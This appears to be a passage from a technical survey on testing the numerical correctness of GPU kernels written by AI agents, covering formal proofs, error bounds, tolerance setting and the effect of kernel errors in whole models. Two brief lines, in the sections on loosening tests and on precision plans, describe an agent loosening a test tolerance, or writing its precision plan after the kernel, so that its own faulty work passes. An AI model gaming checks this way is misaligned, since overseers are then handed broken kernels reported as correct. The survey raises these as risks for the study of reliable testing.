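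To test how well the delays expose races, the researchers had an agent plant synchronization faults, such as a missing barrier. RESOLVE detected 92 of the 143 faulty kernels. Of the 51 it missed, 28 had races that never affected the final result and 3 had faults in code that never ran. The other 20 had conflicts within a group of 32 threads, where the tool can't delay one thread without the others. Running the kernels several times without delays exposed 90 of the 92 detected faults, so only two needed the delays.

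The delays were more useful on mega-kernels, which combine all or a large part of a neural network into one GPU program. RESOLVE found four previously unreported issues in three mega-kernels, and three of the four appeared consistently only with delays. Two of the four were clear bugs in the LUCE kernel. One bug was in a barrier that counts blocks of threads as they arrive, where one block could reset the count after others had arrived. The other was that several blocks wrote their intermediate results to the same memory.

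The other two issues were in kernels that send each token to a few of the network's experts. When an expert was full, the kernel dropped some tokens, and which ones it dropped depended on which blocks arrived first. The reference implementations always drop the same tokens. It isn't settled whether this difference is a bug, and the answer may depend on how much a repair slows the kernel. Agents repaired all four issues. Three of the repairs changed the running time by less than 2%, but one of the token-dropping kernels became 10.5% slower.

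After the repairs, that slower kernel matched a simple PyTorch version bit for bit. RESOLVE couldn't finish the process for the other two mega-kernels. One of them picks the expert with the highest score, and when two scores are close, a tiny rounding difference can change which expert it picks. Kuiper's ≈ relation can't handle this because the output is a position in a list rather than a number close to the right one.

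### Equality in floating point itself

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) prove that a kernel gives exactly the same single-precision results as a formal version of the PyTorch code. In the proof, additions, multiplications and comparisons follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic, including those for rounding, overflow and NaNs.

Functions like exp are harder because the floating-point standard doesn't fix how to round them, so different libraries may return slightly different results. Browne and colleagues treat exp as an unknown symbol, much as regression verification uses placeholders. For example, if two versions of the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), both apply the same symbol to −x and then perform the same addition and division, their results must be equal, whatever exp returns.

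Sigmoid can also be written as exp(x) ÷ (1 + exp(x)), which is equal over the reals. The proof would rightly fail for this rewrite, because at x = 100, exp(x) overflows and the rewritten version returns NaN, while the original returns 1.

In the experiment, language models wrote kernels for 30 KernelBench tasks, with up to five attempts at each. A Lean-based tool checked whether each kernel was equal to the reference, and VerCors checked whether its threads used memory safely and without races.

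| Problems passed, out of 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reference (Lean) | 18 | 30 |
| Safe use of memory and threads (VerCors) | 23 | 23 |
| Both in the same attempt | 11 | 22 |

The Lean proofs cover a version of each kernel that runs the threads' work in sequence. A fixed translator produces this version on the assumption that the kernel has no races, so a kernel that passes only the Lean check may still give wrong results on a GPU. Browne and colleagues also chose tasks that their translator could handle, so the pass rates don't apply to KernelBench as a whole.

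The most informative failure came from a kernel for ELU, a function that uses the exponential for negative inputs. GPT-5.6 Terra had used a faster, less accurate version of exp. The translator gave the faster version a different symbol, so the proof failed, and the model went back to the standard version in its next attempt. RESOLVE would treat the same substitution as correct, because Vedadi Gargary and colleagues gave both versions of exp the same specification in Kuiper. Neither tool measures how much accuracy the faster version loses, which the user would need to know.

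The Lean check also found differences that don't exist over the reals. Floating-point formats have a negative zero, and one kernel returned it where the reference returned positive zero. This would affect few programs, though dividing 1 by the two zeros gives infinities of opposite sign. More seriously, a softmax kernel found the largest input with a function that ignores NaNs, while the reference passes them on. GPT-5.6 Terra made this mistake in all five attempts.

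Like bit-for-bit testing, this kind of proof rejects many useful optimizations, because the order of additions is part of the specification. Browne and colleagues weren't trying to write fast kernels, so this did little harm in their experiment.

The reference is also not fully exact. Martínez and Sorensen point out that PyTorch's own matrix multiplication adds its products in an unspecified order. A kernel can therefore equal the formal version of the PyTorch code and still differ from PyTorch in the last digits when both run. Similarly, the results for exp carry over only if both programs use the same exp, and they may not if the reference runs on a CPU and the candidate on a GPU.

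### A proved limit on the difference

A theorem can also state how far apart the two versions may be. *Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs* (Carbin, Kim and colleagues, 2012) studies programs that give up some accuracy to save time or energy. The programmer adds a "relax" statement, which allows a variable to take any value within stated limits, and a "relate" statement, which specifies how the relaxed run must compare with the original.

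One of the examples looks for the largest number in a column of a matrix. To save power, the computer keeps the matrix in unreliable memory, so each number it reads may be wrong by up to e. The relate statement requires the largest value in the relaxed run to be within e of the largest value in the original run.

The proof compares the two runs step by step. Suppose the largest values so far differ by at most e. The next numbers the two runs read also differ by at most e. Each run keeps the larger of its two numbers, and changing two numbers by at most e each changes the larger by at most e. The largest values therefore still differ by at most e after this step and, by induction, at the end, however long the column is.

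This limit covers the largest value but not its position in the column. If the column contains 7, 10 and 9, and e is 1, the relaxed run might read 8, 9 and 10. Both runs report 10 as the largest value, but the original finds it in the second row and the relaxed run in the third. If a later step uses the row number, the programmer needs another theorem that covers the position.

The same method works for limits unrelated to rounding. Carbin and colleagues also apply it to a search engine that shows fewer results when its server is busy. They prove that the search engine shows at least ten results if the original would show ten or more, and otherwise shows the same number as the original.

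Each of these proofs took more than 300 lines for a small piece of code. The method's language has only whole numbers, so someone has to work out a limit on rounding errors separately and supply it as an assumption. The method also compares two runs of largely the same program, but an AI agent may have replaced the whole algorithm.

Some tools calculate the rounding error themselves. *Sound Mixed-Precision Optimization with Rewriting* (Darulova, Horn and Sharma, 2017) describes one that reorders arithmetic to reduce the error and then stores some variables in smaller, faster formats. An analysis of the code guarantees that the total error stays within a limit set by the user. The optimizer can therefore change the results slightly, whereas a proof over the real numbers would put no limit on the rounding error.

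For more aggressive changes, a guarantee may not be possible. *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision* (2014) describes a method that makes random changes to a program and keeps those that make it faster within a chosen precision. The method produced versions of Intel's handwritten numerical routines that were up to six times as fast, and sped up a physics simulation and an image-drawing program by more than 30%. It estimates the largest error by searching for inputs that maximize the error, which can provide strong evidence that the error is small, but not a proof.

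A proved limit can also be too loose to help. Driscoll and colleagues decided against error bounds for Volta because reordering the additions in a GPU kernel can cause huge errors on contrived inputs, and a worst-case bound has to allow for them. For the sum at the start of this section, the limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ holds only for numbers between −1 and 1. If the numbers can be as large as 10¹⁶, any valid limit must be at least 1, which is useless when the expected answer is near 1.

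## How large a numerical difference should be allowed?

A tolerance has to accept correct versions and still catch faults. Rounding sets its lower limit, because two correct programs can differ by as much as their rounding errors combined. Error analysis, a branch of numerical mathematics, can estimate this limit. The people who use the result set the upper limit, since they know how much error they can accept. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no tolerance will work, and the program needs a more precise number format or a better algorithm.

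### Errors in the result and errors in the input

The forward error is the distance between the computed result and the exact one. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed result exactly right. In an example from lecture notes on Netlib, a program computes √2 and returns 1.4. The exact value is 1.41421…, so the forward error is about 0.0142. Because 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, the backward error is 2 − 1.96 = 0.04.

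The condition number measures how strongly a result reacts to its input. It is the relative change in the result divided by the relative change in the input that caused it. In the example, a 2% change in the input goes with a 1% change in the result, so the condition number is about 0.5. Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, gives a rule of thumb that connects the three, with both errors in relative terms and ≲ meaning "at most about":

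forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

Some problems have a much larger condition number. Subtracting 1 from 1.001 gives 0.001, and subtracting 1 from 1.002 gives 0.002. A 0.1% change in the input doubles the result, so the condition number is about 1,000. If the input already contains an error from measurement or earlier rounding, even exact arithmetic will magnify the relative error about a thousandfold. Two versions of a program can disagree widely on such a problem while both have a tiny backward error, so the disagreement isn't evidence of a fault in either.

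### The error in a sum of products

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, computes many sums of the form x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. The program rounds each product once. The product then goes through at most n − 1 additions, each of which rounds again. Every rounding multiplies a value by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size, so the computed sum is the exact sum of slightly altered products. If nu is less than 1, the relative change to each product is at most

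γ = nu ÷ (1 − nu)

This is a limit on the backward error. It leads directly to a limit on the forward error:

|computed − exact| ≤ γ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

The limit holds for every order of addition, so it covers any regrouping an optimizer might make. Two versions that are both within the limit can differ from each other by up to twice the limit.

For 4,096 products in single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴ and nu is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the error is at most about 0.024% of the sum of the products' absolute values. In bfloat16, u is 2⁻⁸ and nu is 16. The formula requires nu to be below 1, so it gives no error bound in this case.

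The worst case is very unlikely. As Mary, in *A New Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, points out, it requires every rounding error to have its full size and the same sign. If the signs vary like coin tosses, most of the errors cancel, and the total typically grows with √n instead of n. Numerical analysts had long used this as a rule of thumb. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved a version of it for rounding errors that are independent and average zero. In place of γ, their limit has a constant close to

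λ × √n × u

The tester chooses λ according to how sure they want to be that the limit holds. For a sum of n products, the limit fails with a probability of at most about 2n × e^(−λ²/2). With 4,096 products and λ = 6, this probability is at most about 1 in 8,000. For the same sum in single precision, √n × u is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the limit is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a tenth of the worst case.

Even this limit is useless for bfloat16, because √n × u is 0.25 and, with λ = 6, the full formula allows an error of almost four times the sum of the absolute products. The format is in fact unsuitable for long sums. If a program adds up 4,096 ones in bfloat16, the total reaches 256 and stays there. Neighbouring representable numbers are 2 apart at that point, so the next sum, 257, falls midway between 256 and 258 and rounds back to 256. *Stochastic Rounding* (Connolly, 2021) calls this stagnation.

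Kernels usually limit rounding error by keeping the running sum in single precision and rounding to bfloat16 only when they store the result. That final rounding adds an error of at most 1/256, or about 0.4%, of the result. If an agent moves the running sum to bfloat16 to save memory, the formula in the code stays the same, but a sum of 4,096 ones comes out 94% too low. The tolerance therefore depends on the precision used at each step as well as on the formula.

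The sum of ones also breaks Higham and Mary's assumptions, because all its rounding errors have the same sign. Other exceptions they list are adding moderately sized whole numbers, which causes no rounding error, and repeated inputs, which repeat the same error. Their follow-up paper, *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, proves that much smaller error limits are possible if the data average close to zero. A tolerance fitted to such data may therefore be too strict for sums of positive numbers.

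### When the terms cancel

Dividing the forward limit by the size of the exact sum gives the relative error:

relative error ≤ γ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|) ÷ |x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ|

The fraction on the right is the condition number of the sum. It is 1 when all the products are positive, and it grows without bound as positive and negative products come closer to cancelling. For example, if the absolute values of the products add up to 1,000 but the sum itself is 0.001, the condition number is a million. With 4,096 products in single precision, the probabilistic limit on the error is then 0.023, which is 23 times the correct answer.

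No relative tolerance is right for all sums of products, because the relative error of a correct program has no upper limit. An absolute tolerance has to grow with the size of the products, which can't be determined from the output. The outputs of the original and changed code are therefore not enough to set the tolerance.

### How a fixed tolerance fails

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a KernelBench task that applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. The benchmark's test allowed an absolute difference of 0.01, about 4,000 times that average, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

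Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes on 4 of 60 KernelBench tasks in bfloat16, and on 2 of them under the stricter tolerance for single precision. The tolerance had also let two wrong kernels pass in their own experiments. One applied softmax separately to each chunk of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. They recorded it as 1.74 times as fast as the baseline and treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast. They investigated it because the hardware can't move data that quickly.

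Agarwal and colleagues recommend measuring the error relative to the whole output. One of their checks divides the square root of the sum of squared errors by the square root of the sum of squared reference values, and requires the result to be below 2%. An output of all zeros gives 100%, however small the correct values are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether the rows of a softmax add up to 1. Any of these checks would have caught both kernels.

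More random inputs of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because every such input to the wide softmax gives tiny outputs. When Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed the *KernelBench* test, they compared 5 random inputs with 100 on a set of 100 kernels and found no kernel that passed on some inputs and failed on others. That supports using only five inputs of this kind.

To measure what the test misses, Du and colleagues planted 10,303 small faults in correct kernels for 188 tasks. They scored the test on the 7,384 faults for which they had found a valid input that pushed the error past the tolerance. The test, run on its own inputs, missed 16.9% of them. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults, such as passing results through a 16-bit format before storing them. Du and colleagues used the 0.01 tolerance throughout, whereas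 the version of the benchmark's code that Agarwal and colleagues quote allows only 0.0001 in single precision. With that tighter tolerance, the test would probably miss fewer precision faults.

A tighter tolerance and harsher inputs both catch more faults, but both eventually reject correct kernels. Together they raised the share of faults detected by 8.5 percentage points in a hardened version of the benchmark. Du and colleagues attribute 4.5 points to the tolerance and 4.0 to the inputs. When they multiplied the inputs to a sum of 4,096 terms by 300, a correct single-precision kernel exceeded the tolerance if the inputs had mixed signs. The rounding error grew with the inputs, while the output stayed small because positive and negative terms cancelled. If the inputs all had the same sign, the kernel passed even with much larger values, because the output grew too, and the relative tolerance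 therefore allowed a larger error. Du and colleagues also rebuilt a fuzzer from Sarkar's description that varies the magnitude of the inputs by a factor of a million, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

Sometimes the reference is the less accurate version. Shi gives an example from RMSNorm, a common step in language models that divides each row of numbers by its root mean square. For one number in the gradient calculation, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a double-precision calculation gave 0.00146491. PyTorch's bfloat16 version, the usual reference, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A test that compares the kernel with PyTorch rejects the kernel even though the kernel is more accurate. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks on which the single-precision reference fails the benchmark's own tolerance when compared with a double-precision version of itself, so scores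 on these tasks are meaningless. On one of them, the reference is off by up to 0.74.

The right tolerance can also vary between inputs to the same kernel. For the RMSNorm gradient, Shi found that correct versions need atol and rtol of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs, but 0.125 on rows whose root mean square is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies earlier errors. Using the larger tolerance for all inputs would make the check 20 times looser than ordinary inputs need.

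### Tests become looser over time

When a correct kernel fails its test, a developer can raise the tolerance. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances. An automatic detector found 125 changes that loosened a tolerance and 70 that tightened one, with 13 changes in both groups. Shi then checked a random sample from each group by hand, corrected for the detector's mistakes, and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

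Some of the loosening was surely justified, since many of the original values were guesses, but a few of the new tolerances are hard to defend. One test in Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A test in vLLM, which runs language models, allowed differences of up to 0.5 plus 50% of the reference value. It passed a kernel that read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted its output. The developers later fixed the kernel and cut the tolerance to 0.01 or less.

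Shi's count doesn't separate changes by agents from changes by people. An agent that has to make a failing test pass can also just loosen the tolerance, and it can do so far more often than a person can.

### A separate limit for each output

Shi's tool, numoracle, uses the particular input to calculate the allowed difference for each number in the output. The tester writes a reference program much like an ordinary PyTorch one and adds the precision plan. For RMSNorm, the plan might be to compute the root mean square in single precision, store the normalized row in bfloat16, multiply it by the weights in single precision, and store the result in bfloat16. The references for Liger-Kernel took 10 to 29 lines each.

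The tool runs this reference in double precision. Alongside each number it keeps a record of how far a correct kernel could be from it at that point. Part of the record is a fixed allowance for errors that may not average out. The rest describes random errors and the roundings that caused them. Each operation updates the record:

- Rounding adds a new error of at most u times the size of the number.
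- Adding two numbers combines their errors. If the errors come from different roundings, they combine like the short sides of a right triangle, so limits of 3 and 4 give 5. If they come from the same rounding, they add up to 7.
- A function such as the exponential multiplies the error by the function's slope at that point. The tool adds an allowance for the curve and for inaccuracy in the GPU's version of the function.

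A tolerance that ignores shared rounding errors can reject correct code. For example, a kernel might multiply each of 4,096 ones by 1 + 3/512 and add up the results. Bfloat16 rounds this factor to 1 + 4/512, so every product has the same error of 1/512 and the sum is off by 8. An analysis that treated the errors as independent would set the limit at only 1.42 and reject the kernel. The limit from numoracle is 17.1, so the kernel passes.

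At the end, each output has a fixed allowance D, a worst-case total W for the random errors, and a typical scale R for them. Its limit is

B = D + the smaller of W and λR, with λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ))

N is the number of outputs, and δ is the allowed probability of a false alarm for the whole call, which Shi sets to one in a million. For a kernel with 37,000 outputs, λ is about 7.3. λ grows slowly as δ shrinks, so a tester can demand very few false alarms without making the limits much wider.

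A second check tests the final rounding. Suppose the exact result before rounding is 1.505, and a correct kernel could be off by up to 0.0001. The neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1.5 and 1.5078125, and their midpoint is about 1.5039. Every value from 1.5049 to 1.5051 is above the midpoint and rounds up, so a correct kernel must store 1.5078125. A faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits stores 1.5. The first check accepts 1.5 because its error of 0.005 is less than B, which is about 0.006, but the second check rejects it.

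### How well numoracle works

Shi tested 13 operations from Liger-Kernel, vLLM and Unsloth, another training library. numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs on each of two GPU models. Of these, 3,960 used the original kernels and 30,000 used variants with harmless changes, such as a different block size. On one of the GPUs, Shi also planted 124 faults that changed the output, and numoracle found 116 of them. Four sets of fixed tolerances each found between 59 and 83.

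| Test | Correct runs rejected, ordinary inputs | Correct runs rejected, rows close to zero | Faults found, out of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0% | 0% | 116 |
| Formula proposed for AMD's aiter library | 18% | 0% | 83 |
| The libraries' own tolerances, where they have them | 8% | 15% | 77 |
| 0.01 for both atol and rtol | 6% | 24% | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 34% | 47% | 59 |

The formula in the second row is a partial remedy. It calculates one tolerance from the number formats, the length of the sums and the largest number in the reference output. Its author proposed it to replace an absolute tolerance of 100. Shah and Shrestha use a similar shortcut for sums, a tolerance that grows with √N and the scale of the data. Both are easy to calculate for an operation that nobody has run before, but neither accounts for how an error carries through several steps.

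Part of numoracle's advantage in the table comes from its reference, because the fixed tolerances compare each kernel with PyTorch in the kernel's own low precision. Shi therefore also tuned 400 sets of tolerances, some of them against a double-precision reference. Among the sets that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of Liger-Kernel inputs, the best found 31 of the library's 53 faults, compared with 50 for numoracle. Tolerances chosen with full knowledge of the faults and the test runs found up to 52, so a fixed tolerance can be as good as a calculated one on inputs already seen. But the same tolerances rejected more than half of the correct runs on rows close to zero.

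The faults came from seven editing rules, so the 116 may not predict performance on real mistakes. Shi also replayed nine past changes to the libraries. In eight of them, numoracle detected an accuracy fault in the old version and accepted the corrected one. These included the vLLM memory error, which numoracle found in all 120 runs. After the developers fixed that error, numoracle still rejected the kernel in 83 of 90 runs with a certain data layout, because of a second fault, which the developers repaired later.

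Unlike the others, the ninth change was meant to make one Liger-Kernel operation match the version in Hugging Face's library. Liger-Kernel's version had been more accurate, so the developers added a rounding step. Both versions are accurate, so numoracle accepted both. It has a second mode that treats the reference's rounding as part of the required behavior, but its limits in that mode were too wide to detect this change. Anyone checking a refactoring has to choose between the modes first. A candidate that is more accurate than the reference should suit users who want good answers, but it may not suit those who have to reproduce earlier results.

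### What numoracle assumes and what it misses

The one-in-a-million false alarm rate applies to a model of rounding. On a real GPU, the same input usually produces the same rounding errors every time, so the rate doesn't describe repeated runs. The model assumes that each error averages zero given the earlier ones, which is plausible for varied data but false for a list of identical numbers. The tool has a stricter mode that drops this assumption and uses worst-case limits. In that mode it still found 50 of the 53 Liger-Kernel faults, though in fewer of the runs. The limits widen more for longer calculations. They became 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide for matrix multiplications in 4-bit and 8-bit formats, and 4.4 times as wide for cross-entropy, the usual measure of a language model's error.

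The tool also relies on a description of the hardware. Before testing on a new GPU, it spends up to a minute comparing the GPU's built-in functions with double precision on about four million inputs. These measurements showed that the matrix hardware on both GPUs tends to cut digits off instead of rounding to nearest. The resulting errors don't average out to zero, so numoracle counts them at full size. In one stress test, they reached almost twice the allowance Shi had first set, and Shi had to widen it. Such measurements can expose wrong assumptions about the hardware, but they can't prove that the remaining assumptions are correct.

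Numoracle returns "inconclusive" if a calculation might overflow or divide by zero within its possible error. In tests with unusually large or small inputs, this happened in 634 of 17,016 runs on each GPU, all involving half-precision results close to the largest number the format can hold. A person then has to decide whether such inputs matter, or test them another way.

Three of the eight missed faults came from misplacing the small constant that RMSNorm and similar operations add to avoid dividing by zero. This usually changes the result by about one part in a million, well within the rounding error of bfloat16. On rows with values close to zero, the constant dominates, and numoracle found the fault every time. Another change counted as a fault made the kernel more accurate. Three of the changes to vLLM left its largest error unchanged.

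A test that accepts every correct result can't catch a faulty kernel on an input where the kernel returns numbers that a correct one could also have returned. Exposing the fault requires a different input or a check of intermediate results. For example, an extra rounding in the loss for each row of a batch can't be detected if the test checks only the average over all rows.

Checking one call takes 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU, typically about 80 times as long as the kernel itself. This is fast enough for a test suite but too slow for checking every call in production. Writing the precision plan may be the larger burden. Shi's plan for one operation described a bfloat16 product as single precision, which caused false alarms until an audit corrected it. A plan that was too loose would have hidden faults instead. Kernels written by a language model normally come without a plan, so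 somebody has to decide which roundings the model was free to choose. If the agent writes the plan after writing the kernel, it can declare its own loss of precision to be intended.

### Tolerances from past runs

A tolerance can be calibrated from measured errors, without error analysis. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) runs a correct kernel many times and records the largest error in each run. The tolerance is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors, set separately for each kernel and number format.

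The new tolerances were far stricter than the ones Sarkar had picked by hand. For attention, a central operation in language models, the half-precision tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.0000229, a factor of about 2,200. Sarkar applied the new tolerances to seven faulty kernels that each had a correct counterpart. The share of the faulty kernels' runs that failed rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels, or 1.1%.

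That false alarm rate is probably too optimistic, because Sarkar measured it on the same runs used to set the tolerances. Shi calibrated the method on ordinary random inputs of a single shape, then tested it on new runs. It rejected 32% of the correct runs for Liger-Kernel, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM. On rows close to zero, it rejected at least 90%. Even when Shi calibrated on the test inputs, the method rejected 2% to 5% of correct runs and found 99 of the 124 faults. The calibrated tolerance is a single absolute number, so it doesn't adjust when the error grows with the input.

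Calibration is still useful if nobody can write a precision plan, for example because the program is a commercial simulation with secret source code. The calibration runs should cover the same kinds of inputs as the later tests, including the awkward ones. It also helps to set aside some correct runs to measure the false alarm rate, since the runs used to set a tolerance will nearly always pass it.

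### Bounds for every input in a range

Static analyzers calculate a limit on rounding error from the code, without running it. The user states the range of each input, and the tool returns a limit that holds for every input in those ranges. The limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for adding three numbers between −1 and 1 is an example. If a tool can calculate limits for both the reference and the candidate, the sum of the two limits is a safe tolerance for comparing their outputs.

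As Shi notes, most of these tools bound the worst-case error for programs that work on individual numbers, not whole arrays. FPTaylor expresses the total error as a sum with one term for each rounding and searches for the inputs that make it largest. It suits single formulas with up to a few dozen operations, such as a step in a physics calculation. Daisy handles formulas of about the same size and can also choose a number format for each variable. Gappa works on short routines, such as a math library's sine function. It often needs hints from an expert, but it can produce a proof that a proof assistant can check.

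Analyzing larger programs requires shortcuts. SATIRE, a tool that Arnab Das and colleagues published in 2020, simplifies parts of a formula during the analysis and can handle more than 100,000 operations, enough for a sizeable matrix multiplication written out in full. Type systems for rounding error instead make the error limit part of a function's type, much as ordinary types record whether a value is a number or text. The checker analyzes each function once and reuses its limit wherever the program calls it, so it can handle programs with many thousands of operations. Numerical Fuzz, one of these type systems, guarantees a limit on relative error and therefore leaves out subtraction, because cancellation would make the guarantee impossible.

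As with the sum of three numbers, a wide input range can make any of these limits too loose to use. Branches are also a problem, because a tiny rounding error can make the reference and the candidate take different ones. The tools are therefore most useful for a short formula with known input ranges, such as one converting a sensor's voltage to a temperature. In that case, they can justify one fixed tolerance for every reading the sensor can produce.

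## Do differences that are small in one place stay small in the whole system?

A change to a function can pass a well-chosen tolerance test and still alter what the whole program does, because other code uses the function's output. Some later steps shrink a difference and others magnify it. A step that makes a decision can turn a tiny difference into a completely different result. Differences can also build up when an agent makes many changes in a row, even if each one is within tolerance.

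### How a difference travels

Suppose an agent rewrites the part of a heating controller that calculates the room temperature, and the new result can differ from the old one by up to 0.01 °C. The controller converts the temperature to Fahrenheit, which increases the maximum difference to 0.018 °F. It then sets the heater's power at 50 watts for each degree Fahrenheit below the target, so the power can differ by up to 0.9 watts.

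The numbers 1.8 and 50 are Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times that amount. When one step feeds the next, the constants multiply, so these two steps together have a constant of 90.

If the agent has also rewritten the last step, that step adds a difference of its own. Write ε₁ for the difference that reaches the step, K for the step's constant, and ε₂ for the difference the rewrite adds. The final difference is then at most

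K × ε₁ + ε₂

If the new power calculation can be off by 0.5 watts, the total is at most 50 × 0.018 + 0.5 = 1.4 watts.

Some steps have a constant below 1. For example, averaging 100 readings divides an error in one of them by 100. But in a long chain, the limit can become too large to be useful. Forty steps with a constant of 2 give a limit of about a trillion times the original difference, although the real difference may be much smaller.

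Many programs also contain decisions, which may have no Lipschitz constant. If a shop charges $5 for shipping on orders below $50 and nothing from $50 up, a one-cent difference in the order total can change the shipping charge by $5. But not every decision causes a jump. Suppose a tax is 10% of income up to $20,000 and, for higher incomes, $2,000 plus 20% of the amount over $20,000. Both formulas give $2,000 at the boundary, so a small difference in income that switches the formula changes the tax only slightly.

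*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) describes a mostly automatic way to prove that a program has no jumps. Where a program chooses between two branches, the tool proves that neither branch has jumps, then checks that both give the same result wherever a tiny change could switch between them. The tax rule would pass this check, but the shipping rule would fail. The tool succeeded on 11 of 13 classic algorithms, including several for sorting. Sorting involves many decisions but has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so if no number in a list changes by more than 0.01, the value at each position in the sorted list won't either. The proofs don't cover rounding.

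Whether a small change causes a jump depends on which output people use. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that as road lengths change, the length of the shortest route changes gradually, but the route itself can switch abruptly. The switch matters to a driver who has to follow the route, but not to a delivery company that only estimates fuel costs.

Choosing the option with the highest score causes the same kind of jump. If every score can move by up to e, the leader may drop by e while the runner-up rises by e, so the choice can change only if the leader was ahead by 2e or less. An error of 0.005 in each score can turn 7.31 and 7.30 into a tie, but it can't affect the choice between scores of 9 and 4.

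### Accepted kernels inside real models

A neural network passes its data through a long chain of operations and often ends by choosing the highest score. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when kernels that have passed a tolerance test run inside such networks. The study used 1,160 optimized kernels from the KernelBench leaderboard and from CUDA-L1, an AI system that writes kernels. All had passed the usual test, with atol and rtol both set to 0.0001 for single precision and 0.01 for the 16-bit formats, half precision and bfloat16.

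The researchers put the kernels into 13 models that answer questions, classify images or text, or transcribe speech. In each trial, they replaced every occurrence of one operation in a model with one new kernel. They then ran the original and modified models on the same inputs and counted a negative flip whenever the original model's final answer was right and the modified model's was wrong.

| Effect on the model | Replacements, out of 2,739 |
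|---|---|
| At least one output changed | 1,514 (55.28%) |
| At least one negative flip | 1,141 (41.66%) |
| More than 10% of outputs changed | 248 (9.1%) |
| Accuracy moved by no more than 0.5 percentage points | 2,594 (94.7%) |
| Accuracy rose by more than 0.5 points | 24 (0.9%) |
| Accuracy fell by more than 0.5 points | 121 (4.4%) |
| Accuracy fell by more than 50 points | 11 (0.4%) |

The median replacement changed only 0.07% of outputs, but in the worst case, the accuracy of the language model Gemma-4-E4B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 67.0% to 5.5%.

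Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. When Gemma-4-E4B solved math word problems in bfloat16, the median replacement changed about a third of its answers. The median rate of negative flips, in which a correct answer becomes wrong, was 3.4%, but the median change in accuracy was −0.05 points. Most of the changed answers must have been wrong before and after. Someone choosing between models may care only about accuracy, but a company that has checked its system's answers to particular questions would have to check the changed ones again.

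The number format made a large difference. On the same kind of math problems, the median replacement in another language model, Qwen3-8B, changed none of the answers in single precision, 2.4% in half precision and 18% in bfloat16. On multiple-choice questions, the bfloat16 figure was only 0.9%. More math answers changed probably because the model writes out many tokens to solve each problem, and each token depends partly on the earlier ones, so one changed token can alter everything after it. On a multiple-choice question, the model makes a single choice among four options.

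### Near ties and broken kernels

If rounding is the only cause, answers should change mostly where the model's top two choices had nearly equal probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between those probabilities for image and text classification and for multiple-choice questions. In replacements that changed up to 1% of outputs, 11.3% of inputs had a gap below 0.05, and these inputs accounted for 95.5% of the changes.

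But in the 35 replacements that changed more than 10% of these outputs, the model's answer changed 62% of the time even when its first choice had led by at least 0.5. Ordinary rounding errors shouldn't overturn such clear decisions, so these kernels were probably doing something wrong that the tolerance test missed.

Some faults are easy to see. Three of the kernels replaced the last operation in Gemma-4-E4B, which scores each possible next token. In half precision, two of them cut accuracy on MMLU by 59.5 points, because 840 of the 1,000 questions had at least one answer option with an infinite or NaN score. The third kernel changed no answers. A check for invalid values on inputs from the real model would have caught the two bad kernels without anyone having to choose a tolerance.

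The accuracy loss in the image classifier ConvNeXT is harder to explain. Two of three kernels for one of its operations cut accuracy on one set of images by about 52 points in all three number formats. Rounding is an unlikely cause because its effects would have been very different in single precision and bfloat16. All three kernels contain the same multiplication and addition formula. The main visible difference is how they assign rows and columns to GPU threads, and Wang and colleagues don't establish why that matters. ConvNeXT on these images and Gemma-4-E4B on MMLU account for the 11 largest drops.

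To separate the effect of an error's size from other faults, the researchers also ran 6,928 trials in which they kept the original kernels and added random noise to their outputs. They tried noise of up to 0.01 per number, which would pass the tolerance test, on a larger Gemma model answering MMLU questions in half precision. Adding this noise to an operation that rescales numbers after attention changed 73.6% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 47 points, while adding it to the final scores changed no answers.

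This fits the rule for choosing the highest score. Only the choice follows the final scores, so noise of 0.01 can change it only if the top two are within 0.02 of each other. Noise added earlier passes through the rest of the network, and the same operation occurs in many layers. The noise may also be larger relative to the numbers at that point. Still, the broken Gemma kernels caused the damage in the final operation. An operation that tolerates small errors can fail badly if a kernel returns invalid values.

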